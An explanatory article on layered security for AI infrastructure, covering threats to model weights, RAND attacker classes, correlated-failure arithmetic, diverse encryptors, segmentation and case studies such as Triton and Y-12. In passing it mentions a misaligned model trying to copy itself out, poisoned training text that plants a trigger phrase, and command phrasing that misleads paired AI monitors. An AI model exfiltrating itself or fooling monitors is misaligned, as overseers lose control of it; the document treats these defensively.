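# Defence in Depth for AI Infrastructure: Designing Security That Survives a Breach

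## AI infrastructure, its attackers and the idea of defence in depth

AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, computing clusters, networks and services on which organisations train and run AI models. Its most valuable asset is usually the model weights, which are files of numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's permission or restrictions. Intruders may also want to steal, damage or disable other assets, such as research code, customers' conversations and the machines themselves.

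Defence in depth means protecting something with several different safeguards, so that an attacker does not succeed just because one of them fails. The usual alternative is to rely on a perimeter, which is the boundary between an organisation's systems and the outside, together with the controls that guard it. Perimeters have failed at organisations that spent heavily on security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, lists several US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the victims. The study also gave this field most of its vocabulary.

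### One model's path through the infrastructure

Developers scrape much of a model's training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they never have exclusive control of it, and a thief gains less by taking it than by taking the model's weights. But an attacker can try to poison the model without breaking in, by planting text on websites that a developer will later scrape. The text might, for instance, teach the model to write flawed code whenever a certain phrase appears. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection on RAND's scale, requires developers to hold all outside data in an isolated staging area until automated detection and human reviewers have cleared it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that reliably detecting poisoned content remains an open research problem.

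The data goes to the training cluster, where thousands of specialised chips on one fast network adjust the weights over a long run. An intruder here can copy the weights or the training code, which may matter as much. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and some of the insights behind such gains fit into a few lines. An intruder can also stop the run or quietly make it worse. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, warned that sabotage with only a gradual effect would be very hard to detect and could still set a developer back substantially.

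The cluster periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights that lets engineers resume training after a crash. Checkpoints are useful to a thief because each is a complete model stored on disk, and people forget where they put them. RAND treats additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a distinct attack vector (a method of attack), and Thiergart noted in May 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. An attacker who replaces a checkpoint with an altered one corrupts every later model trained from it. If an attacker deletes checkpoints, the developer loses the training progress they recorded.

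The model moves from storage to a research environment, where staff adjust and study it, and to the serving machines that answer queries. RAND observed that popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) gives its users in the research environment full access to the weights. The serving machines are exposed because customers expect to reach them over the internet at all hours. An attacker who controls one can copy the weights, read conversations, change the answers or cut off the service. Even without controlling a machine, an attacker can send queries through the public interface and train an imitation on the replies, a technique known as distillation. Some developers also let other organisations run a model on their own premises, which puts a copy of the weights in a building the developer does not guard.

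The control plane is the set of services that create, configure and authorise machines and workloads. Customers never see it, but it may be the best place for an intruder to be. An intruder there could create a new machine and give it permission to read the model weights, instead of breaking into a machine that already holds them. The intruder could also switch off logging, change which code the cluster runs, or delete the cluster.

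Staff reach all of these parts through laptops and accounts, and an attacker who takes over an engineer's account can do whatever the engineer can do. The route in may have nothing to do with AI. RAND recounts that the breach of the password manager LastPass started on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in a media program that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Some staff also steal from their employers. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took over 500 documents on chip design.

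### Theft, sabotage and disruption

Security engineers sort these harms into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, or more plainly theft, sabotage and disruption, and no single defence protects against all three.

The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes them harder to steal because a defender can try to slow all outgoing data. But no one can recall a stolen copy, so nearly all of the defence against theft has to work before the transfer finishes. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by early 2024.

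Sabotage involves data travelling inwards, sometimes as little as a few altered lines of training code, so a limit on outgoing traffic does nothing against it. It helps to have proof that the software in use is the software somebody approved. For this, RAND recommends a "gold image", a read-only reference copy against which engineers frequently compare every running copy. A mismatch means there has been a breach or a mistake, and either needs fixing. Spare capacity, backup power and practice in restoring service help against disruption.

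These aims conflict. Keeping an extra copy of the weights in a second data centre helps a developer survive an outage but also makes the weights easier to steal. RAND's highest security level puts secrecy first, so engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault. Thiergart and colleagues leave part of the choice to the developer. They take their building rules from ICD 705, the US government's standard for rooms that hold secrets, and apply different rules depending on whether the developer fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

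RAND's study covers only the theft of weights, so a developer that meets one of its levels has learned little about its exposure to poisoned data or a sabotaged training run. Thiergart argues that this gap will matter more once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Progress may then compound so fast that a rival who has already caught up, and has no need to steal, still gains by delaying everyone else. A developer sabotaged at that point might never recover its position. The argument depends on a forecast of how fast automated research will progress, and Thiergart grants that nobody knows how long a recovery would take. Covert sabotage would still be a serious harm if progress were slower.

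### Attackers and their means

For its 2024 study RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 attack vectors that could help someone steal weights. A vector qualified if the researchers found evidence of its use in the real world, if most experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several testified to cases that had never become public. The list falls into nine categories:

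- running unauthorised code, usually through a software flaw
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing that system, for example through a configuration mistake
- methods specific to AI, such as distillation
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or reading a device's stray emissions
- physical access, from a planted USB device to a military takeover
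- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, meaning bribery, extortion or a planted job candidate

Money spent on one category does not make up for neglect of another. A company with excellent software security is still vulnerable if one of its administrators can be bribed.

RAND then sorted attackers by "operational capacity" (OC), a scale that combines people, time, money and existing access. Each class has a matching security level (SL), the protection a system needs to thwart attackers in that class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same classes in their 2026 study of algorithmic insights.

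| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
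| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, with state infrastructure built over decades | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

A disgruntled researcher has legitimate access but not ten colleagues or a million dollars. RAND still put such insiders in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate.

The experts also scored the feasibility of each vector for every class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5. Each score estimates the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with ordinary protections. Eight vectors were rated infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for the state-backed classes, so a company planning only for criminals would leave them open. The scores are rounded averages of opinion. The experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels,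 with some believing that the SL3 measures would stop anybody and others holding that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and they are best read as calibrated judgement. It is also cautious about SL5, describing an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

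Thiergart and colleagues based the threat model for their draft of March 2026 on the last row of the table, which describes about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research. They aim to protect research, software, and model inputs and outputs as well as weights. They also count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though this first draft contains no measures specific to that danger. RAND quotes training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. An attacker on the SL5 scale could have paid for either several times over, so a defender cannot rely on expense alone to deter one. An attack may also cost a state far less than the stated budget because, as RAND points out, states reuse tools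 and access they have already paid for.

Capable AI models complicate this table because they can do some of the work it measures in skilled people, months and dollars. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in real cyber operations. It also reports that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software was once a job for specialists, and Thiergart described how somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the Linux kernel as early as May 2025.

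These findings establish that attackers use AI and that the tools are improving quickly. They do not measure how much time or money AI saves attackers, but the likely direction is clear enough to plan for. A small group with good models can do work that used to need a larger one, which moves it into a higher category in the table. Automation also makes it easier to repeat attacks, and RAND's scores describe only one attempt. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Faster attacks also leave defenders less time to respond. RAND's SL3 measures give a company seven days to install critical updates on production systems, which is a long time if a model can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours.

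### Why perimeters fail

Most intruders do not need to break through a perimeter, because they can pass it in ways that look like normal activity, such as logging in with a stolen password or session. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs could feasibly get in through exposed credentials, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or misconfigured systems. They were rating the theft of algorithmic insights, which leak more easily than weights, but an attacker after weights can also start with a stolen password.

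An attacker who compromises a software supplier can get past a firewall, which will not normally block a library that an engineer chose to install. AI developers are exposed to this because they build on large stacks of open-source software, each piece of which depends on others. RAND's cases include the December 2022 compromise of a package used by PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models. The same 2026 ratings put software supply chain attacks within reach of every class of attacker, whereas tampering with hardware takes physical access or manufacturing connections that amateurs lack.

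Insiders are inside the perimeter from their first day at work. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, a level whose measures are not designed to stop them.

Attackers can also use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot have fixed. These are not especially rare. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic, and cited a database listing at least 186 vulnerabilities discovered in 2022 alone that had been used in real attacks. Perimeter controls are also software and have flaws of their own. In July 2026, an intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for others, gave the AI industry a case to study.

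### From trenches to reactors to networks

Defence in depth, or planning for the front line to fail, is older than computing. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by Thomas Wellock of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, credits the strategy and its name to the French and German armies of the First World War. They dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points, so that an enemy who took the front line had not yet broken through. Engineers at Hanford, the wartime plutonium works in Washington State, borrowed the language. Their "lines of defense" ran from trained operators and sealed fuel rods through shielding walls and backup cooling to a "last ditch" shutdown system that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators.

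In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw the American nuclear industry, put the principle in writing. It held that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense were also breached" (quoted in NRC, 2016). The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have been first used in nuclear work at Hanford a year later, and the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress in 1965.

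*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), from an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, is the fullest statement of the nuclear version. It sets out five levels, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails. Conservative design and good construction prevent abnormal operation. Control and surveillance systems catch deviations early. Safety systems deal with the accidents that the designers foresaw, accident management limits those that go further, and an emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from any release. Prevention has priority because a plant becomes less predictable the further it strays from normal conditions. The group also insists that having several defences does not justify running the plant with one of them missing. This rule is also relevant when a company wants to turn off a slow security check because others remain.

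In computing, the levels reduce to three: preventing an intruder from acting, detecting one who acts anyway, and recovering by removing the intruder and restoring a state the owner can trust. Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, credits the National Security Agency with first applying the military strategy to networks, and describes its basic purpose as slowing down an attacker who has already gained access. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to advanced AI in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They found that fields which rely on layered defence have damaging failures, complex systems and great uncertainty about what might go wrong, and they saw the same conditions in AI.

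The analogy is imperfect because intruders, unlike faulty pumps and valves, look for the weakest barrier. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* identifies a further difference: unlike safety systems, the fences, locks and alarms around a nuclear site are not independent levels, because each can only detect or delay an intruder, and both functions depend on somebody responding. The same holds in a data centre. If an intruder needs four hours after the first alarm to copy the weights, and the security team needs six to cut the connection, the intruder will get the weights even though every layer worked as intended.

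Ee and colleagues use a nuclear accident to show both the value and the limits of defence in depth. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. The accident disabled three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, one through the fall and two through the break-up of the aircraft. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

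### Assume breach and zero trust

Under the principle of "assume breach", engineers design each part of a system as if an intruder already controlled another part. The checkpoint storage team asks what would happen if the training cluster were hostile, and the cluster's team asks the same about the control plane. RAND requires a version of this from SL3 upwards, where defenders must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, whether as insiders, through zero-days, or because they have studied the system for longer than its developers. RAND therefore requires independent security layers, each of which defenders believe would hold even if all the others had completely failed. SL3 requires two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

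Zero trust applies the same suspicion to individual requests. In a traditional network, a machine can often read a file just because it is inside the perimeter. Under zero trust, a request's origin does not make it trusted. When a training job requests a checkpoint, the storage service checks which job sent the request, which machine it runs on, whether that machine is in an approved state, and whether the job may read that file. It repeats these checks for every request. Someone who uses a stolen laptop on the office network therefore gets no more access than the laptop's owner had. RAND ties its first four levels to successive stages of a zero-trust scale from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, from "Traditional" at SL1 to "Optimal" at SL4.

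Zero trust checks that a request is authentic and permitted, so it lets through requests from a corrupt engineer with valid permissions or from malicious code that has taken over an approved job. Stopping these requests takes a different kind of safeguard, such as a rule that a second person must approve any copy of the weights, or an outbound connection too slow to transfer them.

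## Choosing layers that do not fail together

RAND's highest level calls for eight independent layers, but a developer can easily have eight safeguards that are not independent. A designer can check for this on paper by listing every safeguard between an intruder and the goal, assuming that one has failed completely, and noting which of the others would still block the intruder. The designer then restores that safeguard and repeats the check with the next.

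Suppose a developer keeps its checkpoints in a storage service behind six safeguards:

- engineers log in with a physical security key
- the storage network accepts connections only from the training cluster
- the storage service checks whether each job may read each file
- a key service releases the decryption key only to approved jobs
- a second engineer must approve any copy
- a device on the outgoing line limits how fast data can leave

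The developer has six layers against an intruder with a stolen laptop, but five of them can fail together if they depend on the same identity service. Suppose that service decides who counts as an engineer, which jobs have approval and who may approve a copy. An intruder who controls it can log in, grant the permission, collect the key and supply the second approval. The intruder can also log in as a network administrator and rewrite the connection rule. Only the limit on the outgoing line remains, and only if nobody can change its setting remotely.

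The exercise therefore needs a second pass, in which the designer removes something that several safeguards depend on, instead of a single safeguard. This could be an administrator's account, a supplier, a software library, a building's power supply or an encryption algorithm. When several safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The cause may be as small as a password or other credential, such as the one shared across workloads in the July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

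### The arithmetic of joint failure

Layers that share no component can still fail together, because some attacks are hard for any defence to catch. For example, an intruder who uses an engineer's real account during working hours is hard to spot for both a login check and a program that looks for unusual traffic.

Let θ be the chance that a layer misses a given attack. It is small for a clumsy attack and large for a subtle one. Take two similar layers, and assume that for any particular attack one layer's success or failure has no influence on the other's. The chance that both miss the next attack is then the average of θ² over all the attacks that might arrive:

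P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over attacks, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between attacks. A designer who multiplies the two failure rates together gets (E[θ])². Since variance is never negative, the true figure is either the same or worse, and it is the same only if all attacks are equally hard to catch. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee derived this result in the 1980s for computer programs written to the same specification.

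Layers that tend to miss the same attacks can let through far more than independent layers would. Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If they failed independently, all three would miss 0.1 per cent, or one attack in a thousand. Now suppose that 90 per cent of attacks are easy and each layer misses 2 per cent of those, while the other 10 per cent are hard and each layer misses 82 per cent of those. Each layer still misses 10 per cent overall. But even if the layers fail independently within each group, all three miss 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³, which is about 5.5 per cent of attacks, or 55 times the figure for fully independent layers.

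| Layers in place | Easy attacks that pass all of them | Hard attacks that pass all of them | All attacks that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary layer | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Two ordinary layers | 0.04% | 67% | 6.8% |
| Three ordinary layers | 0.0008% | 55% | 5.5% |
| Two ordinary layers and one specialist | 0.02% | 6.7% | 0.7% |

Even 5.5 per cent is too low an estimate for a capable attacker, because it is based on only one attack in ten being of the hard kind. An attacker who can choose will use the hard kind every time and get past all three layers 55 per cent of the time. Reducing that to below 0.1 per cent with more layers of the same sort would take 35 layers in total.

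The last row of the table adds a specialist layer that misses half of the easy attacks but only 10 per cent of the hard ones. It performs poorly alone, missing 46 per cent of the attacks in this mixture, but as a third layer it is about eight times as useful as another ordinary layer.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, make the same point about intrusion detection systems, programs that watch for hostile activity. For two different systems A and B, which on average miss shares Q<sub>A</sub> and Q<sub>B</sub> of attacks, the variance in the formula gives way to a covariance:

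P(both miss) = Q<sub>A</sub>Q<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. A pair with negative covariance does better than independent layers would. A buyer who picks the two products with the best average performance may therefore not get the best pair.

Nobody can measure θ for every possible attack. Littlewood and Strigini suggest sorting attacks into types and estimating how often each system misses each type. They would also split the types by conditions such as network traffic, because heavy traffic may cause two systems to miss attacks at the same time. Even if the layers are not independent within a type, together they cannot miss more of that type than the best layer misses alone, so the estimates give an upper limit on the miss rate. In the example,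 that limit is 2.8 per cent for the set with the specialist and 10 per cent for three ordinary layers. Without some assumption about independence, a designer therefore cannot show that the second and third ordinary layers add anything.

Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities in security against engineers who object that attacks are deliberate, not random. They argue that a defender still does not know who will attack, when, or how, and that probability is the proper language for such uncertainty. They concede that statistics will hardly help with a one-off attack by a hostile government, and that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively. For AI developers who fear attacks by states, this makes the figures for each type of attack more useful than the average, which depends on a mix of attacks that the attacker controls.

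### Evidence from 27 programs

The classic test of independence came from software reliability. Engineers had hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately, then using the output that most versions agreed on. If the teams made different mistakes, the majority output would nearly always be right.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile, all from the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million realistic inputs. The versions were individually very good, and six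 never failed. But more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that any reliability estimate for a multi-version system must include the effect of dependent errors.

The students worked separately but made mistakes in the same places, because parts of the problem were harder than others. Security teams also tend to overlook the same things, because they attend the same courses and read the same incident reports.

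The experiment does not show that diversity is worthless. Littlewood and Strigini point out that systems built from several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions. They distinguish three ways of pursuing diversity, which differ in how much the designer has to know:

- Separation keeps layers away from shared causes of failure, for instance by giving two log stores different buildings and different administrators.
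- Forced diversity makes the layers differ in kind, for instance by running them on different operating systems, in the hope that their unknown flaws will differ too.
- Tailored diversity picks each layer for its strength against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

Only tailored diversity requires the designer to know what each layer is bad at. The specialist in the table is an example of tailored diversity. So is the limit on outgoing data in the list of six safeguards, because it slows a thief with valid credentials as much as one without.

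AI has made diverse software much cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was long the main obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one, and that people have begun to experiment again now that language models can write the code. If one model writes all the versions, however, they also share that model's habits. Similarly, if a developer has two AI monitors check its engineers' commands but builds both on the same underlying model, a command phrased to mislead one may well mislead the other. The developer can check this by testing both monitors on the same attacks and counting how often they fail together.

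### Two encryptors and one algorithm

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies forced diversity to the cables between a developer's sites. It requires all traffic between sites to pass through at least two network encryptors in series, from different suppliers. An encryptor scrambles everything passing through it, and its partner at the other end unscrambles it. Someone who taps the cable and has broken the outer encryptor still sees only the scrambled output of the inner one.

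The rule follows the US National Security Agency's (NSA) "Rule of Two". The NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* explains how government bodies may protect classified data with commercial products. Its design for connections between sites uses two nested, independent encryption tunnels. Thiergart and colleagues intend the second supplier to protect against one maker's mistakes in firmware, hardware design, key management or network protocol handling.

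Buying the two layers from different suppliers does not guarantee that they are independent, since both suppliers may build on the same open-source library. One supplier may also have two unrelated products. According to *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, an article by the defence electronics maker Curtiss-Wright, the NSA now accepts a single manufacturer for both layers if the manufacturer can prove that their code and cryptographic implementations are sufficiently independent. This is a better test than comparing suppliers' names, but it is harder for a buyer to apply.

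Neither test covers the algorithm, the mathematical procedure that both devices follow. The draft requires encryptors that have passed a US government validation scheme, which works from a short list of approved algorithms, so two devices from rival firms may well agree on their keys the same way. Any weakness in the mathematics would be present in every correct implementation. An eavesdropper could use the same method against both devices, so adding the second would only roughly double the work.

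This became a practical concern in late 2026. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular pair of encryptors is affected. They said the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these algorithms by mid-2027.

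A developer should make the same move, but if both encryptors move to the same new algorithm, they will again share a dependence. The main post-quantum standards rest on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical method by which a quantum computer could attack some problems on such lattices faster than anyone had thought possible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using the method against the actual standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The panel expected the method to improve, but could not say whether improvements would ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

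The panel's advice suits the paired encryptors well. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards and encourages hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematical foundations. A hybrid device derives its key from two separate exchanges, so an eavesdropper has to break both. The panel also wants engineers to be able to replace a scheme quickly. Few approved alternatives exist so far, and the panel urges standards bodies to add more, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

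It also matters when a layer is added. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted traffic to read later, and a second encryptor installed next year will not protect data recorded this year. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency advises owners to isolate and monitor equipment they cannot fix immediately.

Thiergart and colleagues propose another safeguard, one that does not depend on mathematics. It protects the weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that holds all the machines with direct access to the model weights. Any cable carrying the enclave's traffic out of the guarded area must run in hardened conduit or an alarmed carrier, even if the traffic is encrypted. The usual government rule requires this only for unencrypted traffic. With the added protection, an attacker who finds a new way to break the encryption still has to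 reach the cable. Conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings but hard to imagine across a continent. The draft leaves open whether any number of encryptors can secure a long-distance link against a state.

### A vote that caught an intruder by luck

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are the plant's last automatic defence. They work separately from the equipment that runs the process, and shut the process down if, for example, the pressure becomes dangerous. The plant used Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric. Each has three processors that run the same program and vote, so one faulty processor can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown.

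A vote of this kind protects against a broken chip, but not against an intruder who sends the same malicious program to all three processors through the ordinary engineering channel. The intruders had written their malware, later named Triton, to do that, and they had taken over an engineering workstation connected to the controllers. A physical key switch on each controller could have blocked reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes.

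FireEye, the security company that investigated the attack, reported in December 2017 that the program code on the redundant processors had failed a validation check between them. The controllers shut the process down safely, as they would for any internal fault, and the owner began the investigation that uncovered the malware. An earlier emergency shutdown, in June, had not exposed the intruders.

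The three processors did not stop the attack, and they revealed it only because the attackers had made a mistake. Three identical malicious programs would have matched and raised no alarm. A training cluster whose machines compare their copies of the weights has the same weakness. The comparison will reveal one corrupted machine, but not a malicious change to the code that all of them run. A stronger check compares each running copy with a reference that the intruder cannot reach, such as RAND's gold image.

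The June shutdown also shows operators that equipment built to survive accidents tends to report an attack as an accident. A cluster that crashes for no clear reason therefore deserves a look from the security team as well as the engineers who want to restart it.

### Layers that decay behind one another

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores much of the United States' highly enriched uranium. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences with bolt cutters and walked up to the storage building. They painted slogans on the wall, splashed it with blood and hammered at it. The building still stood between them and the uranium, but they had passed nearly everything meant to stop people from reaching the building.

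On paper, the site had fences, sensors, cameras, patrols and armed guards. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that a critical camera covering the area had been broken for about six months and that other security equipment was backlogged for repair. The alarm system produced so many false alarms that guards had grown used to them. Officers inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance workers.

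Each failure made the others worse. Guards normally use a camera to see what has set off a sensor. With the camera broken, somebody had to go and look, and frequent false alarms made each trip seem less urgent. Managers had relied on patrols to compensate for broken equipment, so security depended more on the guards just as they were learning to distrust the alarms. No single repair looked urgent because other layers always remained.

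Safeguards in computing can also decay unnoticed. A program that collects logs may stop, and a firewall rule that an engineer relaxed for one urgent job may stay relaxed for years. The list of layers should therefore give the date someone last saw each layer work and the name of the person who must repair it.

Eight years before the break-in, the political scientist Scott Sagan had argued that redundancy itself can cause such trouble. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he challenged calls for more guards at nuclear sites and described three ways extra guards could make a site less secure. Each additional guard might be an insider working for the enemy. Guards who know that others are on duty may slacken, expecting someone else to act. And managers who feel safer may take greater risks, which cancels out the added protection.

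All three dangers exist in AI infrastructure. Security software is one source of them, because it often needs wide access. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' Orion, a network-monitoring product, and about 18,000 customers received it. More detectors also mean more false alarms, as Littlewood and Strigini note, and so more of the weariness that the guards at Y-12 felt. Even diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations, according to the US government catalogue of controls that Thiergart and colleagues adapt for their draft.

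Sagan's argument shows that more protection is not always better, but it does not show that less is better. The effect depends largely on whether the added person or device creates another way in or acts as a check on the others. Suppose that 20 people can each copy the weights alone, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 18 per cent, and hiring more people raises it. If copying the weights instead requires two of the 20 to act together, a thief needs two corrupt people. The chance that the group contains at least two is 1.7 per cent, provided that nobody recruited them as a pair.

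The other two dangers have organisational remedies. People are less likely to slacken if each alarm has one named person who must answer it. To keep managers from using up their safety margin, the IAEA's advisory group says that a plant may not run with a defence missing, however many remain. Both remedies take discipline, since Y-12 also had rules and was still breached. An organisation that cannot keep eight layers working would do better to have four that it can maintain.

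### Copies and barriers

Redundancy can mean extra copies, which make a secret easier to steal, or extra barriers, which make it harder. Suppose a developer stores a copy of the weights at each of five sites, and each site independently has a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year. An attacker who wants to destroy the weights has to breach all five sites, and the chance of that is about three in ten million. An attacker who wants to steal them needs to breach only one, and the chance that at least one is breached is 23 per cent. If the developer instead keeps a single copy behind five barriers, a thief has to pass all five, but one fire can destroy the weights.

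How much copies help depends on the attack as well as the goal. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses on the internet. The service can keep going even if only one server survives. Fires and floods at distant sites are nearly independent, so the chance of losing all 13 that way is negligible. Attacking all 13 buildings takes close to 13 times the effort of attacking one, and so does guessing 13 well-chosen passwords. But if all the servers run software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who has broken into one needs almost no extra effort to break into the other 12. And if an intruder can use any one server to corrupt the whole set, the intruder has 13 places to start instead of one.

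Before adding a copy, a designer should ask whether the asset needs to survive or to stay secret. Power supplies and network lines hold no secrets, so a developer can duplicate them freely. Public keys and reference lists of approved software can also be stored in many places, as long as every machine can check that its copy is genuine. Developers should keep only as many copies of weights and private keys as recovery requires, and protect every copy, including backups, with the full set of barriers, because an attacker can target the least protected one.

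Some designs give up a little security for a lot of availability, or the reverse. A company can appoint five people to approve transfers of weights and require any three to agree. A thief then has to win over three of them, and the company can still act while two are on holiday. Littlewood and Strigini note that requiring a higher majority makes it harder for corrupt members to decide the outcome, but also harder to reach any decision. Cryptographers can split a key among several machines on the same principle, and engineers have built power-grid control systems from replicas that keep working while an intruder controls one of them.

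Stacked barriers reduce availability because legitimate work has to pass through them too. If a training job needs eight separate checks to succeed before it can read a checkpoint, and each checking service works 99.9 per cent of the time, all eight will be working about 99.2 per cent of the time, which locks the job out for roughly 70 hours a year. Engineers under pressure will want an emergency override, but one override that opens all eight barriers is itself a common cause of failure. The designer's list should include it and note what, if anything, would still protect the weights if an intruder obtained it.

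## Dividing the infrastructure into compartments

Intruders rarely start with access to the model weights. They usually first compromise a machine of little value, such as a laptop or a web server, and spread from there to others inside the network. Engineers call this lateral movement. The main defence is segmentation, which means dividing the network into parts that can reach one another only through controlled connections.

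A designer has to know which parts of the infrastructure need to exchange data before drawing boundaries between them. The NSA's *Network and Environment Pillar*, guidance for the US Department of War, therefore starts by having engineers map the traffic among users, devices, applications and data stores. They then investigate any connection that nobody approved and write rules that allow the necessary flows and block the rest.

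A map of traffic leaves out some of what an intruder can use, so the designer should also map control, drawing an arrow from A to B wherever someone who controls A could take over B or read its secrets. A laptop has arrows to every service its owner administers, and a server that distributes software has arrows to every machine that installs from it. The designer can find everything an intruder could reach from a given starting point by following the arrows until they lead nowhere new. If an ordinary laptop leads to the weights, the designer has to remove enough arrows to break every path between them.

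### Networks, identities and credentials

Separate networks remove the most routes an attacker could take between systems at once. Office computers, research machines, the training cluster, storage and server management can each have their own network, with firewalls that block everything except a short list of connections. A machine that answers customers' queries has to receive prompts and return replies, but it doesn't need to contact the payroll system or log in to the training cluster.

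A firewall achieves little if an engineer uses the same account to read email on one side of it and administer the cluster on the other. Engineers therefore need separate accounts for administration, preferably on separate laptops.

Programs also need their own identities, so that they do not inherit the wider permissions of the machine they run on. In 2024 Wiz, a cloud security company, uploaded a model with hidden code to Hugging Face, which ran it in a container, an isolated environment for a single program. From inside the container, the researchers could query the service that gives each host machine in Amazon's cloud its identity, and so obtain the host's. They used it to list the other workloads on the cluster and read secrets that might have given them access to other customers' models. Wiz recommended a setting that stops containers from reaching the identity service.

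Each identity's credentials should allow as little as possible. A training job's credential might let it read one checkpoint, from 64 named machines, for the next hour. The NSA similarly recommends giving people extra privileges for a particular task and removing them when the task or the allotted time ends.

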